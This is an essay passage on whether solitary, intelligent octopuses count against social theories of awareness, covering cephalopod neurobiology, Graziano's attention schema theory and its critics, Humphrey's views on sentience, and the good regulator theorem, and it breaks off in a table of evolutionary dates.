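# Solitary animals with complex cognition as a test of social theories of awareness

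## What a solitary animal can and cannot test

Octopuses, cuttlefish, squid and nautiluses are cephalopods, a class of marine molluscs distantly related to snails and clams. Octopuses solve problems, explore their surroundings and sometimes play, but most live alone, raise no young and may eat their own kind. This combination is a puzzle for several theories that hold that animals became aware because they had to understand and deal with one another. An aware animal with no history of such dealings would count against these theories, and the octopus is the obvious candidate.

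Evidence that octopuses are clever comes from laboratories, aquariums and the open sea. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Grow Smart and Die Young*, describe octopuses that take the lids off jars, open opaque boxes to reach hidden prey, and pull L-shaped food containers out of crevices whichever way the container lies. Veined octopuses carry pairs of coconut shells and assemble them into a shelter. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *The Mind of an Octopus*, reports that some octopuses also play, blowing a pill bottle around the tank with jets of water, and that they stay interested in objects they have found to be inedible. He also calls octopuses slow learners in mazes and jar tasks. Amodio and colleagues caution that simple mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour, and that an octopus might carry coconut shells merely because it has come to associate them with an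 attack that failed.

The same review finds no long-term bonds in any cephalopod. Common octopuses off South Africa prey on more than 35 species, including their own, and a mating attempt can turn into a fight for survival. Some populations gather more than the animal's solitary reputation suggests.

### Cephalopods in brief

The term "solitary cephalopod" applies mainly to octopuses, not to the whole class. Biologists have described over 800 cephalopod species. A few are nautiluses, which have an external shell. The rest are coleoids, soft-bodied animals with a reduced internal shell or none. Coleoids include more than 300 species of octopuses and their close relatives, about 120 species of cuttlefish, and several orders of squid, one of which hunts and breeds in shoals. These figures and the report of shoaling come from the Brooks Institute's *Cephalopod Cognition and Sentience* (2025),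 a survey of the scientific literature.

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived over 560 million years ago. Godfrey-Smith pictures it as a flattened, wormlike creature, perhaps with simple eyes but without much of a brain. Large nervous systems then developed separately in the two lineages. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, close to the range of dogs, and most of them lie outside the brain. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* puts about 330 million in the peripheral nervous system. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* puts only 45 to 50 million in the brain proper and three-fifths of the total in the arms, with the rest in the optic lobes, which process vision. Some 30,000 nerve fibres connect these parts, which is few for so many cells. The arms seem to do much of their own processing, and even a severed arm can reach and grasp.

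Most of these animals live for between six months and two years, and an octopus usually breeds once and dies. Females may guard their eggs, in one deep-sea case for more than fifty months, but the hatchlings fend for themselves. Amodio and colleagues connect the short life to the loss of the external shell about 275 million years ago. Without a shell, few adults survived for long, and selection favoured early breeding. Nautiluses, which kept their shells, live for up to 20 years and breed repeatedly. A young octopus therefore has about a year to learn about its surroundings, without a parent to learn from.

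### The terms

Writers on this subject use "consciousness" for several different things, and much apparent disagreement comes from that.

Felt experience means that there is something it is like for an animal to see, hurt or want. The sting of shampoo in the eye is felt experience, but the blink that follows is not. Philosophers usually call felt experience "phenomenal consciousness", and many biologists call it "sentience". Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) point out in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* that "sentience" sometimes means only the capacity to sense one's own states as good or bad.

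Attention is the process by which a nervous system or network strengthens some signals at the expense of others. A guest at a loud party, for example, follows one voice while the rest fade into background noise. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) describes attention as a competition among signals for the brain's limited computing resources. Very simple circuits can run such a competition. In a crab's eye, each active neuron dampens the activity of its neighbours, which sharpens the edges between light and dark.

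A self-model is information that a system holds about its own body or processing and uses to predict or control it. People can find a light switch in the dark because the brain constantly estimates where the arm is. These estimates are crude. Graziano (2014) observes in *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* that the brain's model of the arm contains no bones or tendons. A hand resting out of sight under a table will seem to drift within about half a minute.

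Here, a system is aware if it represents itself as having something in mind. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, gives the example of a person looking at an apple. A brain that represents both the apple and the self could report that there is an apple and that there is an "I". To report "I am aware of the apple", it also needs information about the relation between the two. Graziano proposes that this information is a simplified model of the brain's own attention, which he calls the attention schema. He distinguishes attention, a process the brain carries out, from awareness, which is something it knows. Whether awareness in this sense is the same as felt experience is disputed, since a creature might conceivably feel pain without representing itself as feeling pain.

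Mindreading is working out what another creature sees, knows, wants or attends to. For example, a pedestrian is mindreading when she checks that a driver has noticed her before she steps off the kerb.

An octopus that unscrews a jar has behaved cleverly, but this does not show that it has a model of itself, still less that it feels anything when its suckers touch the jar.

### Three claims about social life

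Social theories of awareness differ in strength, and a solitary animal bears on them differently.

The strongest claim is the necessity claim, that no creature can be aware without social cognition. Hardly anyone states it explicitly. An early version of Graziano's theory, which he published with Sabine Kastner in 2011, comes closest. According to the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, it proposes that people's own awareness comes from the same machinery they use to work out what others are aware of. Taken strictly, this would mean that a creature without that machinery has no awareness, so a solitary animal that cannot read minds would not be aware, however well it solves problems.

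The origin claim is that awareness first evolved because of the demands of social life. Andrews and Miller (2025) state it most clearly in *The social origins of consciousness*, where they apply it to felt experience. In their account, animals acquired muscles and more flexible behaviour in the Cambrian period, some 530 million years ago, and so became hard for their companions to predict. This put groups in danger of breaking up. Animals that felt bad when apart from the group and good when near it paid closer attention to the others and stayed together. Andrews and Miller deny that consciousness requires sociality. They also deny that a truly asocial species would lose it, since by then it would be serving other purposes.

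That last point depends on a distinction biologists draw between what a trait first evolved for and what it does now. Fitch and colleagues illustrate it with feathers, which dinosaurs had before any animal used them for powered flight, and which ostriches kept after their ancestors stopped flying. Ostriches' inability to fly is not evidence against the view that their wing feathers took their form when their ancestors flew. The origin claim likewise leads to a prediction about a solitary animal's ancestors, and only indirectly to one about the animal itself.

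The expansion claim is that social life enlarged or reshaped an awareness that already existed. Graziano takes this position in his 2014 paper, where he proposes that a model of attention evolved to help a brain control its own attention and only later served to track the attention of others. He suggests that this change may have come with the rise of the primates about 65 million years ago, or much earlier. On this view, a solitary animal may well be aware, but it should be less inclined, or not inclined at all, to attribute awareness to others.

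The social brain hypothesis is that large brains evolved mainly to manage social relationships. It concerns brains and intelligence, not awareness, so it could be true even if all three claims about awareness were false.

### The logic of the test

Suppose biologists established that a species is aware, that it has no social cognition, and that none of its ancestors had any.

The necessity claim is that everything that is aware has social cognition. If this species is aware but has no social cognition, it alone refutes the claim, however many apes are both aware and social.

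In its general form, the origin claim holds that social demands produced awareness wherever it arose. If awareness arose separately in three lineages, for example, the species just described means that social demands can explain at most two of them. That refutes the claim as a law and weakens it as a tendency. The claim survives if it is restricted to the ancestors of humans, but its defenders can no longer argue that only social life could have produced awareness. They would have to show from evidence about early vertebrates that social life did produce it in that lineage.

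Awareness in a solitary animal is consistent with the expansion claim, under which awareness first existed without social life. Evidence against the claim would require a comparison, for instance one that found no difference in awareness between solitary animals and their sociable relatives.

If the species is solitary now but descends from social animals, it may have inherited awareness from them, as ostriches inherited wings from ancestors that flew, so it is not evidence against the origin claim. The necessity claim as worded still fails, but its defenders could adopt a weaker version, that no lineage can *acquire* awareness without social cognition. The species would not count against that version.

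Finding that octopuses are aware would also be informative, but little could be learned from finding that they are not, because they differ from apes and crows in many ways besides being solitary. They are short-lived and cold-blooded, they grow up without parents, and most of their neurons are in their arms. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who denies that octopuses feel anything, argues in *Phenomenal consciousness* (Humphrey, 2025) that felt experience needs feedback loops in the brain and that warm blood made such loops far more likely by nearly tripling the speed of nerve conduction. If he is right that octopuses feel nothing, the reason may be their cold blood rather than their solitude.

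### Separate evolutionary routes

The octopus is of special interest because its awareness, if it has any, may have evolved independently of ours. In *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) argue that consciousness arose separately in vertebrates, in arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs) and in cephalopods. By consciousness they mean raw, unreflective experience, not awareness in the self-representing sense. They count an animal as conscious if its nervous system builds detailed maps of the world from several senses and it can learn complex new behaviour from reward and punishment. In their judgement only those three groups qualify, and the common ancestor of the three had no brain, so they infer three separate origins. *Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness* draws a similar but conditional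 conclusion that if some members of all three groups are conscious, consciousness very probably evolved more than once.

Distant lineages can evolve similar solutions to a problem when few solutions work. Vertebrates and cephalopods separately evolved camera eyes, in which a lens projects an image onto a retina, because few arrangements of living tissue can form an image. Mallatt and Feinberg borrow a comparison from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. Devices for removing a cork from a bottle pull, push, suck or twist, so the options are limited, but there is more than one. Similarly, vertebrates use the hippocampus for memory and octopuses use the vertical lobe. *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* reports that this lobe has 25 million neurons and accounts for about half of the central nervous system. The comparison between vertebrates and cephalopods is incomplete, because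 researchers have found circuits that encode good and bad in vertebrates and arthropods, but by 2021 nobody had looked for them in cephalopods.

Consciousness that evolved separately in different tissue may still have had the same cause each time. Crows and apes, for example, have differently organised brains, but similar social pressures may have acted on both. Mallatt and Feinberg's argument would therefore give the social theorist three independent cases without settling what drove any of them. Andrews and Miller argue in the opposite direction from the same kind of evidence. They take consciousness to be widespread among animals and infer that it is old. If it originated once, before the lineages split, the octopus would have inherited a consciousness that may have been shaped by whatever social life the earliest animals had. The dates are awkward for this account. If the ancestors of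 octopuses and humans had separated by 560 million years ago, each lineage would have had to solve for itself a problem that arose in the Cambrian, 30 million years later. Estimates of such remote dates are loose, so this is suggestive at most.

### What the test assumes, and how a social theorist can answer

The octopus is a counterexample to social theories of awareness only if it is aware, it is solitary in the relevant sense, and its ancestors were too. A social theorist can dispute any of these claims.

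Solitary animals avoid their own kind except to mate, but they still interact with other animals. Andrews and Miller suggest that many supposedly solitary species have a social life of occasional, scattered contacts. Octopus mating, which is promiscuous and dangerous, may require quick social judgement. Solitary animals also deal with predators and prey. Godfrey-Smith reports the marine biologist David Scheel's impression that captive octopuses track whether he is watching them and try to escape when he is not. If that is mindreading, an octopus could satisfy the necessity claim without ever having had a companion. The strength of this reply depends on how broadly "social" is defined, and a broader definition leaves fewer animals that could count against the theory.

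There is less evidence about the octopus's ancestors, because octopuses have left few fossils. Andrews and Miller argue that group living is older than the Cambrian, and point to immobile animals that grew together on the sea bed. They distinguish group living from sociality, which they define as requiring cognition directed at others, so these crowded animals would be only a beginning. A theorist who appeals to social ancestors is claiming that the octopus inherited its awareness from them and later became solitary.

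The premise that octopuses are aware is best supported by evidence that they have feelings. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues find that octopuses meet seven of eight criteria for sentience. By their definition, a sentient animal need not reflect on its own feelings or understand anyone else's. Humphrey replies that octopuses are highly intelligent but not sentient. He thinks they have "cognitive consciousness", meaning that they can use their own mental representations to make decisions, but without feeling anything. Graziano withholds judgement. In a book extract on Literary Hub, *the octopus an alien among us*, he imagines a device that turns the information in an octopus's brain into speech. It might well report a nearby fish, or that the lid of the jar has to turn, but nobody knows whether it would report an *experience* of the fish.

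A social theorist may also concede that the octopus is an exception and restrict the claim to vertebrates, or to mammals and birds. Social life could contribute to awareness in those animals even if the octopus is aware without it, just as feathers contribute to flight in birds even though bats and insects fly without them.

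## The view that awareness came from understanding other minds

An animal can act on its hunger without knowing that it is hungry, and can follow a moving fly without knowing that it is watching one. Theorists who think awareness has a social origin argue that such knowledge becomes useful once an animal has to predict other animals whose behaviour depends on what is in their minds. An animal that can work out that a rival has noticed food already has much of what it needs to register that it has noticed the food itself.

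Graziano and Kastner (2011) give the most detailed version of this idea in *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience*. They present it as a hypothesis about people and do not call any of their evidence conclusive. The journal published the paper with ten commentaries by other researchers and a reply.

### The argument

Graziano uses his apple example to argue that people can report being aware of something only if their brains hold information about the awareness as well as about the thing. Starting from this point, Graziano and Kastner ask why any brain would produce information about awareness.

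An example with two characters, Abel and Bill, illustrates the view. Bill is looking at a coffee cup. In his brain, the signals that represent the cup have outcompeted other signals and are likely to guide what he does next. Knowing this would help Abel, who is watching him, because people mostly act on what they are attending to. Abel cannot see the signals in Bill's brain, but he can see Bill's gaze, expression and posture. From these, Abel's brain builds a rough model in which awareness is present, comes from Bill and is directed at the cup. The model is physically wrong, since nothing travels from Bill to the cup, but it helps Abel predict what Bill will do.

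Now suppose that Abel and Bill are the same person. He attends to the cup, and the machinery that would have modelled Bill models him instead. The model represents awareness as present, coming from him and directed at the cup. When asked whether he is aware of the cup, he consults this model and says yes. Graziano and Kastner describe awareness as "one's social intelligence perceiving one's focus of attention". A person's model of himself is more detailed than his model of anyone else because his brain has fuller and more continuous information about him.

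They use "model" to mean a representation that the brain builds involuntarily and keeps up to date, not a thought that a person puts into words. The model gives awareness a location, much as vision gives a colour a location. Their example is the eerie feeling that somebody is staring at you from behind. You sense an awareness behind you and aimed at you without seeing a face or hearing a voice, so a brain can evidently represent an awareness that is not its own.

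Graziano and Kastner intend this as an account of felt experience as well as of self-knowledge. They liken the model itself to phenomenal consciousness, and a person's ability to consult the model and report on it to "access consciousness", the philosopher Ned Block's term for what the mind can get at and use. They suggest that thinking feels like something because the brain locates awareness inside the body and so associates it with warmth, touch and stomach aches. They concede that this does not fully explain experience. The argument directly explains why people *report* an inner feeling, and Graziano later argued that little else needs explaining. In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) trace the belief in a non-physical inner experience to the simplified models with which people automatically understand one another, and put it in the same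 category as belief in auras and spirits. Readers who think that a pain is more than a brain's description of itself will take the theory to be about awareness only.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch objected that much of experience has nothing to do with what an onlooker could infer. Abel can see where Bill is looking, but a smell may have no location, and Bill can trace a toothache to a single tooth when no observer could. Graziano and Kastner reply that people can attend to smells, thoughts and feelings as well as to places, and that the model covers anything they can attend to. That settles the model's scope, but it is less clear that watching others would have equipped a brain to model its own attention to a toothache, since an onlooker has so little evidence of it.

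### Evidence from the human brain

If the same brain machinery models both other people's awareness and one's own, then damage to it should impair awareness, shifts of attention should activate it, and interference with it should disturb the sense of self. Graziano and Kastner looked for these effects in two neighbouring regions, mainly in the right half of the brain. The temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet above and behind the ear, becomes active when people work out what somebody else believes, and damage to it impairs this kind of reasoning. The superior temporal sulcus, a groove beside the junction, responds to the direction of another person's gaze and to purposeful movements such as reaching.

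The evidence from brain damage involves hemispatial neglect, a condition that usually follows injury to the right side of the brain. Patients fail to notice or report anything on their left, whether by sight, hearing or touch, and they may lose the idea that there is a left side. One study that Graziano and Kastner cite found that severe neglect most often follows damage to the right temporoparietal junction. Another study found that the most common site of damage in patients with intact basic vision was the right superior temporal sulcus. Magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the temporoparietal junction can also cause symptoms of neglect.

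Other researchers place the damage that causes neglect higher up, in a part of the parietal lobe that helps to control attention. Graziano and Kastner think the disagreement arises partly from the tests. In one, the patient crosses out short lines scattered over a page and misses those he is unaware of. In the other, the patient marks the middle of a single long line. He is aware of that line, so the test measures only a bias to one side. Studies that used the crossing-out test found damage closer to the social regions. Graziano and Kastner infer that there are at least two kinds of neglect, one caused by damage to the control of attention and the other by damage to the brain's model of attention.

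The philosophers Peter Carruthers and Vincent Picciuto accept much of the theory but think that neglect is the wrong evidence for it. A patient who had lost only the model of attention would still attend to lines on the left, so he should cross them out and promptly answer "yes" when one appears. He would instead have trouble telling how things are from how they seem to him. Real patients miss the lines, which suggests that attention itself has failed. Graziano and Kastner reply that awareness and attention strengthen each other, so losing awareness would severely impair behaviour too. This reply saves their prediction but weakens the evidence, because missed lines now fit either account. Graziano and Kastner also predict that someone who neglects the left should be poor at noticing that *another person* is attending to something on the left. This prediction is more useful because damage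 to the control of attention gives less reason to expect that problem.

The temporoparietal junction also responds to unexpected events, such as a flash in an unlikely place. Some researchers conclude that it serves attention in general and has no special social role. Others suspect that two separate regions lie too close together for brain scans to distinguish, and one imaging study did find overlapping activity with separate peaks. Graziano and Kastner answer that related functions tend to be near each other in the cortex, so even two separate regions this close are probably related. This is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than their hypothesis, which requires the *same* machinery to do both jobs.

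Their evidence on the sense of self has a similar weakness. The neurologist Olaf Blanke and his colleagues applied an electric current to the right temporoparietal junction of an awake patient, who then had an out-of-body experience, the illusion of floating outside one's body. Graziano and Kastner take this to show that the brain computes a location for awareness and can get it wrong. In a commentary, Blanke and Michiel van Elk argue instead that the brain's integration of sight, touch and balance is more fundamental than any model of other people, and develops earlier.

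People who find mindreading difficult offer another test. Rogier Kievit and Hilde Geurts pointed out that if people use one mechanism to read both others and themselves, those who struggle with the first should also struggle with the second. They cite a finding that about half of autistic people have severe difficulty with their own emotions, compared with a tenth of the general population. But they also cite a study in which autistic people showed no less empathy than others after the researchers allowed for that difficulty. Autistic people see colours and feel pain and can say so, so trouble with mindreading does not abolish awareness. Graziano and Kastner think autism may bring some loss of awareness of one's own mental processes. They do not predict a general loss, because in their theory awareness depends on modelling attention and not on social skill as a whole.

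### What the overlap can show about evolution

Even if future experiments find that the same neurons are active when a person models someone else's attention and when they model their own, this would not reveal which ability evolved first. Our ancestors may have modelled the attention of others and later applied the model to themselves, or the reverse. The two abilities may also have evolved together, or each child's brain may build one out of the other as it grows. Graziano and Kastner say that they make no assumption about the order, and presume that both abilities evolved at the same time.

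Van Elk and Blanke cite evidence from childhood. Babies show awareness of their own bodies within the first few months, whereas mindreading, as psychologists usually test it, emerges gradually from the fourth year. This is only a hint that people don't learn about themselves by first learning about others, because children need not develop abilities in the order their species evolved them. Graziano and Kastner can reply that noticing what someone is attending to is a simpler skill than working out what they believe, and may develop much earlier.

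Comparing species could settle whether animals first modeled their own attention or that of others. The most informative case would be an animal that does one but not the other. David Leopold, a neuroscientist who wrote one of the commentaries on Graziano and Kastner, noted that mammals and birds range from solitary to highly gregarious, which gives researchers many species to compare. But in 2011 researchers knew almost nothing about whether other animals have regions that correspond to the human temporoparietal junction. The only non-primate mammal Leopold could cite was the sheep, which has neurons that respond selectively to faces, much like those of monkeys. Octopuses have no cerebral cortex, and so no corresponding region to look for. Whether the theory applies to them depends on whether anything in their nervous system models their attention.

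### Animals that cannot read minds

Leopold also came close to asking about solitary animals. He asked whether, if consciousness depends on advanced circuits for social perception, animals without them have a fundamentally different kind of consciousness from ours.

Graziano and Kastner answered that awareness does not depend on social cognition in general. They wrote that an animal knows what awareness is if it can build a rich model of another's attention, and is itself aware if it keeps such a model of its own attention. Their standard is less demanding than the false-belief test, in which a child or an animal must grasp that somebody else believes something untrue. They concluded that consciousness is probably widespread among animals.

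This reply matters a good deal for the octopus because it makes an animal's awareness depend on a model of its *own* attention and requires no companion. An octopus that kept track of its own attention would be aware even if it had never thought about another octopus. The main paper seems to tie awareness to social machinery, but it does not make the necessity claim. It does not quite make the origin claim either, since it leaves the order open. It comes closest when it says that the human brain evolved this machinery to predict the behaviour of complex agents, including oneself. Graziano later put control of one's own attention first, and he kept that order in *Attributing Awareness to Others* (2019).

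The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman, another of the commentators, argued that a sociable animal should be conscious in some form if it can predict what a companion will do by inferring its moods and motives. This would make mindreading sufficient for consciousness without showing that it is necessary, so the argument supports the case for consciousness in wolves or apes but doesn't settle whether the octopus is conscious.

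### Sharing experience, and reading one's own mind

Chris Frith, a neuroscientist at University College London, takes the most openly social view of consciousness among the commentators on Graziano and Kastner. He believes that to understand consciousness one must ask what it is for, and that "its fundamental function is social". In his view, experience is the only product of the brain's work that people can share, even though they think of it as private. Two people who tell each other what they saw can judge a scene more accurately than the better observer could alone. He also notes that humans are the only primates whose eyes have a white surround, which helps onlookers by making a person's gaze easy to follow.

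Frith, however, doubts that tracking attention is central to awareness. People follow one another's gaze automatically, often without being aware of it, and he asks what the feeling of being aware adds. Graziano and Kastner reply that a model of someone else's attention and a model of one's own are separate, even if one mechanism builds both, so a person can easily have the first without the second. Frith emphasizes metacognition, the ability to reflect on mental states and report them.

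Frith's proposal is closest to an origin claim, though it concerns what consciousness does for people and he offers no history of how it arose. It bears mainly on awareness, because people share what they know and can say about their experience. Frith does not discuss solitary animals in his commentary. His proposal may not rule out consciousness in them, even though they have nobody to share it with, because metacognition could also help an animal on its own. An octopus that could tell it was unsure whether it had seen a shark might take a second look before leaving its den.

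In *How we know our own minds* (2009), Carruthers argued that people discover their own beliefs and desires through mindreading, the same ability they use to interpret others. A woman who notices that she has taken a third helping concludes that she must have been hungrier than she thought, much as her host does. On this account, mindreading is necessary for knowing one's own mind. A creature without it could want food and believe that there was some under a rock, but could not know that it had that desire or belief. This does not by itself imply that such a creature feels nothing.

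In their commentary on Graziano and Kastner, Carruthers and Picciuto are sympathetic to the thesis that phenomenal consciousness results when social perception, directed at oneself, adds a concept of awareness to perceptions already available throughout the brain. Read strictly, the thesis implies that an animal without this concept has no felt experience. Yet they also hold that deliberate, top-down attention was at work long before social cognition evolved. If both views are right, a solitary octopus might attend, decide and solve problems without feeling anything. Only evidence of feeling, rather than of skills such as opening jars, could therefore challenge the thesis.

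### Humphrey's introspective animal

Humphrey proposed the social view long before the others. In his 1976 essay *The Social Function of Intellect*, he argued that the higher intelligence of primates is an adaptation to the complexities of social life, an idea associated with the social brain hypothesis. According to *Nicholas Humphrey* (2010), a blog post about the essay, Richard Dawkins credited him in 1984 with also suggesting that subjective consciousness evolved to help animals read the minds of others.

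Humphrey (1982), in *Consciousness*, presented that suggestion as what he called a just-so story. In it, our remote ancestors had "clever brains, but blank minds". They acted hungry or frightened but felt neither hunger nor fear. They could still explain their behaviour from the outside, as a strict behaviourist would, by saying that Humphrey is looking in the larder because he last ate five hours ago. Then, three or four million years ago or possibly much earlier, they began hunting and gathering in close-knit groups, whose members depended on one another but also had new chances to outmanoeuvre one another. Natural selection now favoured individuals who could observe the causes of their own behaviour from the inside. A man who knows that the fire in his hearth sends smoke up his chimney will guess that smoke across the road also comes from a fire. Likewise, someone who has felt hunger drive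 him to the larder will see hunger in another person who goes there.

Humphrey's introspector understands himself first and then projects what he finds onto others, the reverse of the order in Carruthers's account. Humphrey still holds that introspection arose because of social life, so his is a claim about origins. It is also a claim about felt experience, since the early ancestors in his account lacked sensations and emotions as well as self-knowledge. However, the account explains why information about one's own hunger would be useful, but not why that information should come with a feeling.

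In 1982 Humphrey was not convinced that any other species had followed the same path. He was undecided about the great apes and the social carnivores. He wrote of a more solitary animal, "Nothing suggests that the rhino gets inside another rhino's skin." He did not think that living in company was enough either, because he thought explaining behaviour from the outside probably still sufficed for most if not all social animals other than humans.

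His book *Sentience* (2022) attributes feeling to most mammals and birds but not to octopuses or bees, which the publisher's description (Oxford University Press, *Sentience The Invention of Consciousness*) calls "unfeeling zombies". Leonardo's *Sentience*, a critical review of the book, quotes him as suspecting that sentience arrived with warm-blooded animals about 200 million years ago, and as saying that frogs may lack it because in their world "there's no call for doing psychology".

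Humphrey applies the same reasoning to octopuses in an interview about the book, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 311*. He argues that their social life is basic, so they do not need mindreading. He thinks they lack it, and lack felt experience along with it. As further evidence, he says that octopuses do not seek out sensations for their own sake, as a puppy does in play. He acknowledges that the psychologist Nicola Clayton and others are testing this and do not entirely agree with him.

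Of the authors discussed here, only Humphrey counts an octopus's solitary life as a reason to think that it feels nothing. Because this reason comes from his theory, he cannot also use the octopus's supposed lack of feeling as evidence that feeling evolved for social purposes. His point about play is not circular in this way, because researchers can test it by watching octopuses. If octopuses do turn out to feel, he could keep his account of mammals and birds, but he would have to give up the inference from a simple social life to an absence of feeling.

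Humphrey's later theory is also less purely social than his 1982 one. In The Jim Rutt Show interview, he suggests that warm blood let animals roam by day and night in almost any climate, and that this independence gave them a new sense of self while their nerves were also speeding up. If so, felt experience had a partly non-social origin, and understanding others would be a benefit of it and a reason for keeping it. He also allows that a machine might acquire mindreading without feeling anything, so he does not treat the connection between mindreading and feeling as inevitable.

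A solitary warm-blooded animal, such as the rhino, would test Humphrey's theory better than a cold-blooded octopus can. He expects a few odd species of mammals and birds to prove not to be sentient. If solitary mammals and birds turn out to be as sentient as their sociable relatives, then a species can stay sentient without social life, although it could still have inherited sentience from ancestors that lived in groups.

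## The view that awareness came from controlling one's own attention

In 2011, Graziano and Kastner presented the attention schema as a product of the mechanisms people use to understand one another. In later papers, Graziano gives it an older, nonsocial function: helping a brain control its own attention. An animal that hunts alone has to keep its attention on its prey, ignore distractions and notice danger. On this account, an attention schema is useful to the animal whether or not it ever interacts with its own species.

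### The comparison with the body

Graziano and Webb begin their 2015 paper with the problem of reaching for an object. A person could learn to reach by trying combinations of muscle forces and repeating the ones that succeed. Alternatively, the person could work out roughly how muscle forces move the arm, keep track of where the arm is, and plan from there. Engineers call this model-based control. A description of the arm's position is useful for many movements, so the person can change goals without learning each reach separately.

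The brain's model of the body is called the body schema. It can include clothing. The neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes observed in 1911 that women who wore feathered hats avoided knocking the feathers. When the model is wrong, the brain makes predictable errors in controlling the body. If something nudges a hand closer to a cup and the model isn't updated, the next reach goes too far and may knock the cup over. A person can still move an arm that is numb and out of sight, but has trouble aiming it or holding it steady.

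Attention presents a similar problem. A person can direct it deliberately ("top-down" control), but a flash or a loud noise can also capture it ("bottom-up"), much as a shove displaces an arm. It can also move in more ways than an arm can, since it can narrow or spread, and can settle on a place, a colour, a memory or a thought. Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, lists what a model of attention would have to track. This includes whether attention jumped to an object or the brain sent it there, how intense it is, whether a distractor is drawing some of it away, and how it will affect memory, decisions and movement. When someone looks at a hamburger, this model describes the looking, and the brain needs a separate model to describe the hamburger. The model of attention leaves out neurons and synapses because controlling attention doesn't require that detail.

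On this view, a brain has to control its attention, which is complex and always changing. Controlling anything complex and changing works better with a model of it, so a brain that controls its attention well probably has a model of attention, whether or not the animal lives with others.

Graziano (2022), in *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, extends the comparison by noting that the body schema also helps people understand another person's posture and say where their own limbs are. An attention schema could likewise help an animal follow what others are attending to, and it could give humans the information on which they base their claim to be conscious.

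### What the good regulator theorem proves

Graziano has stated the engineering principle with varying strength. In 2014 he called a model "useful" to a controller, but by 2020 he was writing that any creature able to direct its own attention *must* have some kind of attention schema. If a schema is necessary, showing that an octopus directs its attention would be enough to show that it has one, but if a schema is only useful, octopuses may or may not have evolved one.

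The stronger version seems to have the support of a well-known theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system with states S, a regulator with responses R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. With a thermostat, S is the temperature outside, R is what the heating does and Z is the temperature of the room. The conditional probability p(R|S), the chance of each response in each state, describes the regulator's behaviour.

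They measured success by how little the outcome varies, using the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more evenly spread. It doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good, so a thermostat that reliably kept a room far too hot would score well.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is that, among the regulators that minimise the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), the simplest follows a mapping h from S to R, meaning that it always makes the same response to the same state. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. If z₁ is the more common outcome overall, the regulator could make the first response more often and the second less often. The outcomes would then be less evenly spread and their entropy lower, so the original regulator did not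 minimise H(Z). In any regulator that does, therefore, all the responses made to a given state lead to the same outcome. Varying the response does not reduce the entropy further, so the simplest regulator uses only one response for each state.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an online walk-through of the proof, gives an example with three equally likely states. If the regulator chooses its response by coin toss in one of those states, one outcome occurs five times in six and another occurs the rest of the time, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If it always makes the better response in that state, the outcome never varies and the entropy falls to zero.

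This result is much weaker than the title of the 1970 paper suggests. Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only that the regulator's responses correspond to the system's states through the mapping. The mapping may even assign the same response to every state, as the walk-through points out, and then the regulator's behaviour carries no information about the system. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they call these unnecessarily complex. They allow that a model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", without anyone building it explicitly.

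A set of fixed reflexes for controlling attention could satisfy the theorem. For example, a circuit might push attention back to the right by a set amount whenever a flash pulls it to the left. That circuit responds consistently to each state of attention, but it contains no separate description of attention that the rest of the brain could use. Graziano's theory requires such a description, because memory, thought and (in people) speech are supposed to draw on it.

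Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, try to preserve the intuition behind the title. They note that many artificial agents do their tasks with apparently no model inside them. In their version, an observer labels some combined states of the agent and its environment as good, for example those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the combined system stays in good states forever. They prove that the observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the agent updates as signals arrive.

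The theorem covers every good regulator, but the beliefs attributed to a regulator may be trivial, and observers with different ideas of the agent's purpose might attribute different ones. Even when an agent regulates only its own internal state, the model is of its environment and not of itself. An octopus regulating its internal state would, by this theorem, have beliefs about the sea. A theorist could treat the attention process as the "environment" of the circuit that controls it, but the resulting model could still be trivial.

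So neither theorem shows that an animal that directs its attention must have an attention schema. Models often help in practice, though, and results from artificial networks support this for attention. We can only find out whether a given animal has an attention schema by studying its behaviour and its brain.

### The order of evolution

Graziano's accounts of how awareness evolved give the same order of events but differ on the dates and on which animals have which abilities. The table compares Graziano's 2014 paper, Graziano and Webb's 2017 chapter "From Sponge to Human", and Graziano's 2022 paper. Dates are in millions of years ago.

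| Step | 2014 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals compete | 550 to 500 | Perhaps before vertebrates and arthropods split, as early as 650 | 600 or more |
| The brain controls attention centrally | Between 550 and 350 | About 520 in the midbrain; at least 300 in the cortex | With the first vertebrates, and later in the forebrain |
| An attention schema | Alongside top-down control | More than 500, in almost every animal with a nervous system | Alongside control by the forebrain |
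| Use of the schema on others | Perhaps 65, or much earlier | At least 350, if mammals and birds inherited it from a common ancestor | Later, in at least some mammals and birds |

The earliest step is absent in sponges, which have no neurons, and in hydras, small relatives of jellyfish whose nerve net makes the whole body twitch when any part is touched. In the next step, vertebrates acquired the optic tectum, a midbrain structure that turns the eyes, head and body towards whatever stands out. Mammals later added control by the cortex, which allows them to shift attention without moving their eyes (covert attention) and to attend to memories and thoughts.

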